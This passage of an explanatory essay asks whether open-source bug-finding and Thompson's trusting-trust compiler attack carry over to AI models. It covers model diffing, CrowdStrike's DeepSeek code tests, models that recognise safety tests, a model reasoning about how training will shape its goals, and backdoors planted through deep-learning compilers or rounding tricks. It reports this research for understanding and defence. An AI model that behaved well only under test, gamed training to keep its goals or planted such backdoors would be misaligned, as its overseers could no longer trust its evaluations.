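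There is no agreed figure for how much of a model's behaviour these methods explain. In Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable substitute for one small research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Working through the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. Insight into a quarter of the prompts is a real achievement for a file that looks like noise, but it is far from the byte-for-byte match that people can reach when they decompile a program.

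### Comparing two models

A programmer reviewing an update usually uses a diff tool to find the lines that changed, and reads only those. Interpretability researchers have a similar tool for comparing models, the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models at once. Each feature has one vector in model A and another in model B. If the vector is long in A and nearly zero in B, the feature belongs mainly to A.

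The most natural use is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, when most of it should be unchanged. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, 2025) compares a base model with the chatbot trained from it. It found features that people could interpret and that changed the model's behaviour, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

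Comparing models from different companies is harder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured how far a feature belongs to model A as

length of its direction in A ÷ (length in A + length in B),

so that 0.5 means an evenly shared feature and 1 means that only A has it. When they compared Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen using an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama averaged only 0.89. Training favours shared features because each one reduces the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore set aside some features for each model and fixed their length in the other at zero.

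They first tried this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new version recovered more of those 102 than the ordinary one, but it generally raised more false alarms. They argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false alarms because missing a fault is worse than making an unnecessary check.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the method flagged thousands of candidates on real models, only a small fraction of which may correspond to meaningful risks. One feature in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and turning it up produced strongly pro-government statements. The researchers found this feature in all five attempts. They also found a feature in OpenAI's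 gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, and one in Llama for asserting American superiority.

These are the best examples so far of people finding unplanted behaviour by reading published models, but they are less impressive as discoveries than they first appear. The researchers chose to compare Qwen and Llama partly because earlier work had suggested that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the party. A tester could have found the refusals about Tiananmen or song lyrics by asking. Suppressing the American feature had no notable effect, so it is unclear how much it matters in ordinary use. The method also cannot show whether a developer trained a behaviour in on purpose or whether it came from the data by accident. It did provide a way to switch the behaviour on and off, which is good evidence about the mechanism that testing through an API cannot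 provide.

Technical problems also make published weights hard to audit. In preliminary work, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features unique to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the features an auditor most wants to understand are often the hardest to interpret. Steering experiments can also give misleading results. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute used steering to try to make GLM-5 less likely to recognize that it was in a test, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that steering with unrelated directions, such as one about where a book was, changed the blackmail rate just as much. Without that control, the team might have concluded that the change came from GLM-5 being less likely to recognize the test.

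### The skill and computing power it takes

People can learn these methods on cheap equipment. Comparing a 33-million-weight story generator before and after fine-tuning takes less than an hour on one gaming graphics card. Jiralerspong and Bricken worked with models of 8 to 20 billion weights and trained on 100 million pairs of activations, a scale within reach of a well-equipped university lab. They also used language models for much of the labelling and judging that skilled people would once have done.

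The models that most need examining are much larger. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion weights (*GLM-5*, 2026). At two bytes each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, so running the model at that precision takes a server full of data-center chips, and training a crosscoder on it takes further computation. As of March 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken had not tried their method on a frontier model. In *The urgency of interpretability* (2025), Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI but warned that models were improving faster than the tools for understanding them.

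AI agents may narrow the gap by labelling features, proposing explanations and running steering experiments in huge numbers, but they would lack the automatic check that sped up decompilation.

### What outsiders have found by testing

The security company CrowdStrike published one of the most careful tests of an open-weight model in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks while varying an irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. It used 121 versions of that detail and repeated each request five times, for 30,250 requests in all. A language model then scored the security of the answers. CrowdStrike checked 85 of them by hand and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

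With no added detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That comparison is weaker than it looks because R1 gave 250 answers for each version of the detail, so chance could easily shift the difference between two such rates by about four percentage points. With 121 versions, a few gaps of eight points would probably occur by luck. The better evidence is that code also became significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

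A fault like this is very hard for users to notice. A programmer who asks for ten programs should expect about two vulnerable ones normally and about three with the Tibetan detail. Raymond's users could report crashes, but this fault shows up only as a higher percentage of vulnerable programs when somebody compares hundreds of answers.

CrowdStrike could have measured the change through DeepSeek's API, but it ran the published weights to rule out the possibility that a filter in DeepSeek's service was altering the answers. This mattered most for another finding, that the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. The model's written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, but the answer was then a one-line refusal. Outsiders could have found these refusals through the API, but they needed the weights to determine the source. Since CrowdStrike was running the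 model without any outside filter, the refusals had to come from the weights.

Even so, CrowdStrike could not explain the insecure code. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write bad code for particular groups. It found it more plausible that training the model to follow the party's positions had also given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Outsiders cannot easily test that guess without the training data.

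Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research were reading transcripts of standard tests when they noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered in its written reasoning how its present answer might affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some cases the model argued against a bad action because training might reinforce it. The goals it was protecting appeared to be ones its developer would approve of, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

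Højmark and Newman needed the model's reasoning but not its weights, so an API that returned the full reasoning would have been enough. OpenAI's researchers describe related reasoning in the company's own closed models, which speculated at length about how a test would score them by the end of a training stage that rewards successful answers. Published weights guarantee that outsiders can see any reasoning the model writes, which a closed service may hide, but they don't show how a model came to reason this way. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of attempts to work out what training would reward, and say that researchers need to study it throughout training, not only in the finished model. Outsiders would need the intermediate checkpoints that come with a fully open model, or access inside the company, to do that.

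An outside researcher got useful information directly from the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025. These models use nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-5, a closed model. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the researcher calculated the length of each row. About 936 rows were unusually short, probably because those tokens never appeared in training. Of the tokens outside the basic English character set, those with the longest rows included Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites.

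The researcher then asked the models to translate some of these phrases. GPT-5 correctly described one that offers free explicit videos, which suggests that its training data had included the phrase. OpenAI had described gpt-oss's training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. The search also exposed an ordinary fault in GPT-5, which replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people" when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population".

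A patient tester could have used an API, without the weights, to try all 200,000 or so tokens in OpenAI's published vocabulary. The weights provided a shortlist for a closed model as well as an open one. The inference about training data is less certain than the wrong answer itself, because the length of a row depends on several details of training that OpenAI has not disclosed.

Weights can also reveal that a model was derived from another without acknowledgment. In 2024, three students released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images, as their own work. Other developers noticed that, after some renaming, its weight files ran with the code for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a Chinese team. The Chinese team then showed that Llama 3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, an ability that came from data the team had collected but not published. Llama 3-V also made the same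 mistakes as the team's model. Two of the students apologized, and the group withdrew the model. The bamboo-strip test could have been run through an API, but few people would have thought to run it without the match between the files.

### Whether the searches differ enough

The CrowdStrike study illustrates why it helps to have searchers who think differently. Earlier testers had mostly asked DeepSeek's models political questions or tried to get forbidden instructions out of them. CrowdStrike asked for ordinary code and mentioned politics only in passing, so it found a fault that more political questions would have missed.

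A whole class of testers can miss the same fault. Many models now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on a comparison that included Chinese open-weight models and Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the highest score of any model tested, at nearly 80%. If a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, a thousand similar tests may all give the same false reassurance. In terms of the earlier formula, the tests' failures are not independent.

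Interpretability tools are the most promising way around this, because they could in principle find a feature for "this is a test" and suppress it. The experiment on GLM-5 tried that, and its confusing result shows that the method is not yet dependable. For now, testers can do more by making their tests look like real use. CrowdStrike, for example, recommends that companies test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them.

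### A fault without a line to correct

If the burglar alarm's code says "or" where it should say "and", a programmer can fix it by changing one word. The tiny network that did the same job can be fixed just as easily by changing −3 back to −6.2, because a network with three weights is small enough to check in every case. A language model's tendency to write insecure code for Uyghurs comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, which the model also uses for other things, so there is no single weight to correct.

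The cleanest fix would be to remove the training data that caused the fault and retrain the model. But outsiders usually lack the data and the training method, and even the developer would have to guess which data to remove before an expensive retraining run.

Fine-tuning is cheaper and open to anyone with the weights. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on which the original refused or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's line. This is the nearest thing to the repair Raymond had in mind, in which an outsider notices a fault, fixes it and publishes the result. But researchers who later studied a smaller, 70-billion-weight version found that compressing its weights to save memory, a routine step for people who run models on their own machines, brought back some of the refusals. The fine-tuning had apparently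 suppressed the old behaviour without removing it.

Fine-tuning can also create faults. If CrowdStrike's guess is right, the insecure code was a side effect of training meant only to control what the model said about politics. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove one bias therefore has to check its coding, arithmetic, other refusals and anything else that matters, and can still test only a sample of inputs. Software patches can break things too, but a programmer can see which lines changed and which other parts of the program use them.

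A more precise method called ROME, published in 2022, finds the layer where a model seems to retrieve a fact and alters one block of weights there. Its best-known example made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later tests showed that edited models often failed to adjust related answers, and that large numbers of edits could damage their general abilities. Editing also works best on facts that fit in one short sentence, so it is less suited to correcting a tendency to write worse code for certain people.

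Suppressing a feature is another option, but it can have unintended effects, as steering gpt-oss-20b showed. With the copyright feature suppressed, the model no longer refused to supply song lyrics, but it soon drifted into invented text. With the feature turned up, it refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because the recipe was supposedly copyrighted. A company could look for a setting between those extremes, but it would have to test how that setting affected the model's other behavior.

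Many companies work around a fault instead of fixing the weights. They change the model's instructions, filter its outputs or have another program check the code it writes. This can protect users well, but each company has to add the protection itself, and anyone who downloads the model still gets the original fault.

### Where a fix would go

Open-source projects have an upstream version, the main copy that the maintainers control. Someone who fixes a bug sends the change upstream, and once the maintainers accept it, everyone who updates receives it. If two people fix different bugs at the same time, a maintainer can usually combine their changes because each touches only a few lines.

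Fine-tuned models are harder to combine than changes to software. Two people who fine-tune the same model for different purposes may each shift billions of the same weights. Researchers sometimes add the two sets of changes together, which can work surprisingly well, but nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether one repair has weakened the other. This supports Amodei's remark that contributions to models do not build up as they do in software. Marcus likewise says that people cannot build the same kind of community around open weights, because outsiders cannot run or share experiments that need the original data.

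Outsiders can still report faults to the developer, who can use the reports in training the next model. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 was out by October, so a report could in principle lead to an improvement within months. But unlike a patch, a new version differs from the old one in many ways at once, and a user who upgrades to fix a known fault may pick up others that nobody has found yet.

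Faults can also persist in models derived from a faulty one, even after the original is fixed. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's study was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation, and it had picked up R1's bias along with its skills. If DeepSeek corrected R1, somebody would still have to separately repair and retest that model and every other model already fine-tuned or distilled from R1. Semgrep contrasts this with ordinary software, where companies have established ways to trace a bad component and limit the damage.

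The last difficulty is that downloaded copies do not update themselves, and a developer generally cannot tell who is still running an old one. Some users have good reasons not to switch, since a new version may behave differently in a product they have already tested. Users of a corrected model can also undo the correction. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that no developer can permanently align a model with published weights, because anyone can retrain it.

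Closed models have a clear advantage in delivering fixes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users noticed the fault without access to the weights and complained at once, and OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone within days. It could do this so quickly because it controlled the only copy of the model. The same control would have let OpenAI leave the fault in place, and users could not have repaired the model themselves.

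### A verdict on each premise

1. **Many people look.** This is true of testing for popular models, and publishing the weights helps because testers need no permission. Very few people read the internals of the largest models.
2. **Each has some chance of seeing the cause.** Testers mostly see symptoms. Interpretability has uncovered parts of the mechanism behind some behaviours, chiefly in smaller models, but it seldom shows where a behaviour came from. This is the premise that suffers most in the move from source code to weights.
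3. **Their searches differ.** They differ enough for outsiders to find faults that others have missed. Published weights add kinds of search that an API does not allow, though a model that behaves differently under test could still mislead most of the people now looking.
4. **Someone sees how to fix the fault.** Outsiders can often make a fault rarer or work around it. They can rarely show that they have removed it, or that they have damaged nothing else.
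5. **The fix reaches users.** For open-weight models this depends on each user choosing to replace a file, and on somebody repairing every model derived from it. Closed models do better on this premise, provided their developers choose to act.

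## The trusting-trust attack on compilers and its remedies

Linus's law applies to faults that people can find by reading source code. If a tampered compiler puts a backdoor only in the executable, reading the source cannot reveal it, so more readers do not help.

### Where the idea came from

Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, first described the attack in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), after testing the security of the Multics operating system. They considered how an intruder could keep access to a system for years. If the intruder altered the executable files but left the source code clean, the alteration would disappear when somebody recompiled the system. An altered compiler would put it back. Since the Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, it could also pass the alteration on to its own next version. Karger and Schell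 thought this would cost about five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out, and that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

The Pentagon had been counting on recompilation for protection. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) says that its contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code for that purpose. The two officers never built the compiler backdoor, but they did plant a simpler, harmless one in the copy of Multics that its developers were working on, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their original report hinted at this backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, during a security audit at General Motors.

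Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, put the compiler idea into practice. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he credited it to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him identify the document. Karger and Schell gave him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson began with an old programming puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The program cannot simply contain its whole text in quotation marks, because the quoted text would have to contain another copy of itself, and so on forever. The usual solution is to store the text once and use it twice. The same trick works in English:

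> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. Thompson pointed out that a program that reproduces itself in this way can also carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with its own code.

He next showed that a compiler's executable can contain a fact that its source no longer contains. Programmers write the C compiler in C. In a C program, the characters `\n` stand for a new line, and the compiler's source handles them with a rule that amounts to "replace `\n` with `\n`". The rule works, despite looking circular, because the existing compiler executable contains the right number for a new line.

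Thompson wanted to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The existing compiler had no number for `\v`, so it rejected a rule that used it. He wrote the number, 11, into the source, compiled it, and installed the result as the new compiler. He could then replace the 11 with `\v`. The number was no longer in the source, but each compiler executable supplied it to the next. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

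The last step combined the two tricks. Thompson made the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, so that login accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone glancing at the compiler's source would have noticed the added code, so he also made the compiler use the self-printing trick to insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled the altered source once, installed the executable and restored the clean source. Anyone who then used that executable to recompile the compiler from clean source got another altered compiler.

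### Running the original code

In March 2023, Thompson told a conference audience that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, then asked him for it. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), on Cox's blog research!rsc, explains the 99 lines of C and 20-line script he received, which were last modified in June 1975. The code looked at each line of source text as the compiler read it and added its own text after certain lines, whereas Cox had expected something that worked deep inside the compiler. It did nothing if the user asked to see the compiler's intermediate text, where the additions would have been visible.

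Cox ran the code on a simulator of the Unix of that time.

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Clean compiler source | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | Altered compiler source | Altered compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Altered | Clean compiler source | Altered compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Altered | Clean login source | Login program with a backdoor |

The third row shows the attack's key step, where clean source produces an altered compiler. After rebuilding both programs from clean source, Cox could still log in to the system's most powerful account with the planted password.

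Thompson had also tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs. He arranged for the PWB group to copy the altered compiler, and their login program eventually acquired the backdoor. But his first version had a bug that added a byte to its stored text each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that their compiler kept growing. In a 2021 message quoted in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson recalled that "they played with it until they broke the quine part", meaning the self-copying. That left them with a clean compiler, though Thompson was not sure they ever realized what had happened.

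The PWB group, like the engineer who noticed the slow logins caused by the xz backdoor, had found a side effect that a more careful attacker would have avoided. The version Cox ran doesn't have the bug.

### What makes it a trusting-trust attack

Three conditions define the attack:

1. **The behaviour is absent from the source.** The published source of the login program and of the compiler are both clean.
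2. **It targets particular inputs.** The compiler handles almost every program correctly, so ordinary tests reveal nothing. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that a useful attack needs at least two triggers, one for a program worth attacking and one for the compiler itself.
3. **It copies itself into the next generation.** Recompiling the compiler, which would normally remove an alteration to the executable, renews it.

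An attack can do great damage without meeting all three. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to their apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the attack affected more than 4,000 apps. The apps' source code was clean, but the tampered Xcode did not pass its alteration on to later versions of Xcode, so developers could remove the malicious code by installing a genuine copy and rebuilding their apps.

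The attack lasts because it copies itself into each new version of the compiler, but this copying can fail. Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, so a programmer who happened to rewrite one of those lines in the compiler would have stopped the code from copying itself into the next version. Wheeler warns against relying on this, because an attacker can include several triggers in case one stops working.

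Known cases of the complete attack are rare. Apart from Thompson's, Wheeler cites the programmer Mike Stute's recollection of a compiler that a former graduate student had altered. The compiler inserted hidden messages into one program and a backdoor into the login program, and the alteration survived recompilation. This is one person's account, given long afterwards. Cox suggests that such attacks are rare because attackers have much easier ways to get malicious code into other people's software.

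### What Thompson did and did not claim about reading source

Thompson's moral was that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" will protect them from using untrusted code. His demonstration supports the precise claim that clean source does not establish that an executable is clean unless there is also reason to trust the tools that made it.

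Reading source code is still useful despite this attack. Thompson said that even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have become suspicious of his code while it was still there. Most attackers leave some trace in the source, and most faults are honest mistakes that a reader can find there.

Thompson said that the attack gets harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed bug in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". He did not say that detection was always impossible. The alteration was visible in the compiler's executable to anyone who examined it with sound tools. But according to Wheeler, Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, the program that displays machine code in readable form, so that it hid the backdoor.

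Nobody can follow the moral as advice, since nobody can write all their own software and make their own processors. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Wheeler thinks this misidentifies the problem. People have to trust others all the time, but in this case they had no practical way to check independently whether that trust was justified.

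### Compiling twice to check a compiler

Recompiling a compiler from its published source and checking whether the same executable comes out does not detect the attack. Cox's results show that both the clean compiler and the altered one reproduce themselves from the clean source, so both pass.

Using a different compiler for the check is also difficult, because two compilers choose different machine instructions and so almost never produce identical executables from the same source. Someone would then have to determine whether the two executables do the same thing, and no general method can do this for every pair of programs.

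Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a way around this in a very short post in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he had first presented in 2005, worked the idea out and gave it its name. The test uses these items:

- cA, the suspect compiler's executable
- sA, the source code it supposedly came from
- sP, the source code of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced cA (often an earlier version)
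- cT, a second, trusted compiler

If c(s, x) means the executable that compiler x produces from source s, the test is:

stage 1 = c(sP, cT)

stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1) = c(sA, c(sP, cT))

The tester then compares stage 2 with cA, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will differ from the original parent's executable because a different compiler made it, but the two should behave the same way because both came from the source sP. For example, if two compilers each compile a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the executables will differ but both will print 4. Stage 1 and the original parent are themselves compilers, so their output is another executable, and given the source sA they should produce exactly the same file. If cA contains a backdoor that isn't in the source, stage 2 will not match cA.

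Cox's altered compiler, for example, compiles itself, so sP and sA are the same. Suppose a tester has an unrelated compiler that can handle 1975-era C. Stage 1 would be a clean compiler of unpredictable size. Stage 2 would be the clean 10,724-byte compiler, while the suspect executable is 12,918 bytes.

For his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler wrote a formal proof that the test works if its assumptions hold, and had software check every step. He also tried the test on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted and GCC, which is widely used in industry.

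### What the test assumes and what a pass means

The trusted compiler must be able to compile the parent's source and must interpret it as its programmers intended. The parent compiler must also be deterministic, which means that it always gives the same output for the same input. If it writes the current time into every file, for instance, the comparison will fail even if there has been no attack. The trusted compiler does not have to be deterministic, because stage 1 only has to behave correctly and its exact bytes don't matter.

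The tester must also have good reason to believe that nothing in the trusted compiler, the operating system or the comparison tool will interfere with the test. The trusted compiler can still be slow, lack most features, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these two compilations.

The tester uses the second compiler to check the first, so the test does more than move trust from one compiler to another. To defeat it, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in ways that gave the same result. The tester can choose the second compiler after the attack has happened, repeat the test with several others, or write a simple one privately. Attackers usually need only one weak point, but here they would have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose.

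A more technical objection is that two compilers might share a fault. Experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts that the test could therefore miss an ordinary bug. But two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

Shared origins are a more realistic concern. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building other software, checked it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, tcc. The results were identical every time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of his test on a real compiler by anyone else, but says it adds only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common.

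A mismatch does not prove an attack. Wheeler and a colleague made many attempts on GCC that they expected to work but that failed. Wheeler recommends first rebuilding the suspect compiler exactly as its makers say they built it. If the result differs from the original file, the tester is probably missing some detail of the original process.

A pass shows only that the source and the executable correspond. The source may still contain bugs or a backdoor. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry, code that reports on a program's use, to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says that his test would not typically detect this, so someone still has to read the source of the compiler and of its parent. The test makes that reading worthwhile because a careful reader again has some chance of finding any bugs or backdoor.

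### Reproducible builds

Determinism is useful for checking ordinary programs too. A reproducible build always produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same source. Reproducible Builds (2026) notes that anyone may inspect the source of free software, but almost all users receive ready-made executables. If several independent groups rebuild a program and all get the file that its publisher distributes, they have good evidence that nobody tampered with the publisher's build. A mismatch would expose an attacker who had broken into only the publisher's machines.

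Many builds are not reproducible by default, because compilers and other build tools often record the date, a folder name or the user's name in the finished file. When Cox first used the altered compiler on the clean source, for example, the new executable differed from the old one in six bytes because each contained the name of its own source file. Developers have to track down such differences one at a time.

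Debian, a Linux distribution, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, repeated the decision that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering its testing branch if they fail the reproducibility check. It also blocks updates that make an existing package no longer reproducible. Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, reports that the rule took effect on May 9 and applies to the next major version, Debian 14. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and Gevers hopes the number of exceptions will fall.

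The server reproduce.debian.net monitors Debian's official packages and rebuilds them, according to the Reproducible Builds project. In June, the project publicized a demonstration of a Debian system set to install only packages that people had reproduced.

Reproducible builds are not enough to stop Thompson's attack. If everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered file and find no discrepancy. Reproducible builds also would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because anyone rebuilding xz from the tampered release package would have rebuilt the backdoor too.

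### Starting from a program small enough to read

Another remedy is to avoid starting with a large executable that nobody can check. Go's developers build each version of their compiler with an earlier release, and anyone can repeat the chain starting from Go 1.4, which is written in C. A backdoor therefore cannot survive by having the Go compiler compile itself. But the chain still begins with a C compiler, which might have its own backdoor.

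The developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, have gone much further. A build has to start from some existing executables, which they call its seed. In 2019 they halved Guix's seed by removing about 120 megabytes, including GCC, and the next reduction brought it to about 60 megabytes. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a collection of more than 22,000 linked packages, all built up from a single 357-byte program.

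That program, hex0, turns pairs of typed digits and letters into bytes and ignores any comments between them. Its source is a text file that lists the program's 357 bytes with an explanation beside them. A patient person can check the executable against this list, much as a reader could check the burglar alarm's five bytes of machine code. Guix's manual therefore counts hex0 as source. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program called hex1, and further steps lead to GNU Mes and eventually to GCC, with source that people can read at every step.

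The build also depends on software and hardware not counted in the 357 bytes. Guix uses a prebuilt copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, to direct the build, and all of it runs on an existing operating system and processor. A backdoor in any of these could in principle interfere. Wheeler considers his own test a good complement to this approach because testers can use it to check the remaining executables.

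Hardware is the hardest part to check. Wheeler thinks a version of his test could work for chips, but it would need a reliable way to tell whether two chips are the same. Chip designers also often lack the legal right to see everything that goes into their own chips.

### How many people use these methods

In 2023, Cox wrote that "approximately no one" checked whether the executables in systems such as Linux matched their source. Under Debian's new rule, machines now do this checking for everyone who uses its packages. Wheeler lists other projects that take this checking seriously, including Tails, an operating system designed for privacy, and Yocto, a project for building specialized Linux systems, which checks every build automatically. The messaging company Telegram lets people compare its apps with their published source, but Apple encrypts iPhone apps, which makes the comparison difficult.

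The stronger remedies are much less common. Guix is unusual in building so much from such a small seed, and most of the uses of diverse double-compiling that Wheeler mentions are research projects. All of these methods also need the source code, so outsiders cannot use them on most commercial software, whose makers publish only the executable.

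## How far the compiler attack maps onto model training

Applying Thompson's attack to AI requires deciding which step in making a model corresponds to the compiler. Semgrep raises the possibility that a model inherits behaviour from something earlier in its lineage, but does not say which step would pass it on. The three candidates are the conversion software that prepares a finished model for a particular chip, the training program that turns data into weights, and the existing models that developers increasingly use to help make new ones.

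| In Thompson's attack | If conversion software is the compiler | If training is the compiler | If an existing model is the compiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The trained model's weights and architecture | The training data | The data, instructions and code that people approve for the new model |
| Compiler | The conversion software | The training program | The model that writes or grades training examples, or writes training code |
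| Executable | The converted model | The weights | The new model |
| Next compiler | The next version of the conversion software | The next version of the training program | The new model, once it helps to make its own successor |

A candidate matches the compiler attack if it shares three of the attack's properties: the behaviour is absent from the source, appears only for particular inputs, and copies itself into the next compiler.

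### Software that prepares a model for a chip

Developers usually train a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. Before putting it in a product, they often run it through a deep-learning compiler, which merges and rearranges the steps of the calculation so the model runs faster on a particular processor.

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a dishonest compiler of this kind can add a backdoor. They altered TVM, a compiler widely used in industry. The image and text models it converted gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger was present and lost no accuracy on other inputs. The text trigger did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a tester would be very unlikely to find it by chance.

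The behaviour is absent from the source here, so a developer who checked the training data, the architecture and the weights would find nothing. The attack is also selective. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the Cambridge group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the compiler recognizes what sort of model it is converting, such as an image or text model, much as Thompson's compiler recognized the login program.

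But the backdoor does not copy itself, because a deep-learning compiler such as TVM converts models, not other compilers. Developers build TVM with an ordinary compiler, so rebuilding it from clean source would remove the alteration. To make the alteration survive, an attacker would also have to tamper with the ordinary compiler, which would be Thompson's original attack with a new target.

The added instructions also remain in the converted file. Clifford and colleagues decompiled one language model and found that the instructions made up about 600 of the 12,000 lines in a function. They considered it intractable in general to find such a backdoor without already knowing about the attack. AI agents have since become good at reading executables, so that judgement may be out of date.

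A compiler can cause problems even if nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, because each small addition disappears in the rounding, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Deep-learning compilers routinely reorder steps. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured the effect on ordinary inputs and found differences of less than a millionth, which never changed a model's answer.

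They then showed that an attacker could prepare a model in which such tiny differences switched on a backdoor. The trigger did nothing before conversion, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the model. Once an official, unmodified compiler had converted the model, the trigger worked every time. This held for six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware.

This is nearly the reverse of Thompson's attack, because the compiler is clean and the attacker has tampered with the source, which here is the weights. Replacing the compiler with a fresh copy would not help. Testing should cover the converted model, since that is what people will use. Other routine processing can have a similar effect. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that stayed dormant until somebody compressed the weights.

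Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In 31 of them they found what they call natural triggers, inputs that get a different answer after conversion. They searched for inputs where the model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change which ranked first. "Backdoor" seems too strong a word, since nobody planted the triggers or chose which answer the converted model would give. Still, the finding shows that testing a model before conversion cannot guarantee its behaviour afterwards.

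### Training as the compiler, data as the source

Poisoned training data looks like a closer match for Thompson's attack, since Karpathy and others describe training as a kind of compilation. A developer trains a model on data they believe is clean, and the resulting model contains a backdoor.

In Thompson's attack, the backdoor was "absent from the source" in the sense that an uncompromised compiler would have turned the same source into a login program without the backdoor. A backdoor caused by poisoned training data is not absent in this sense, because an uncompromised training program would probably produce the same backdoor from the same data.

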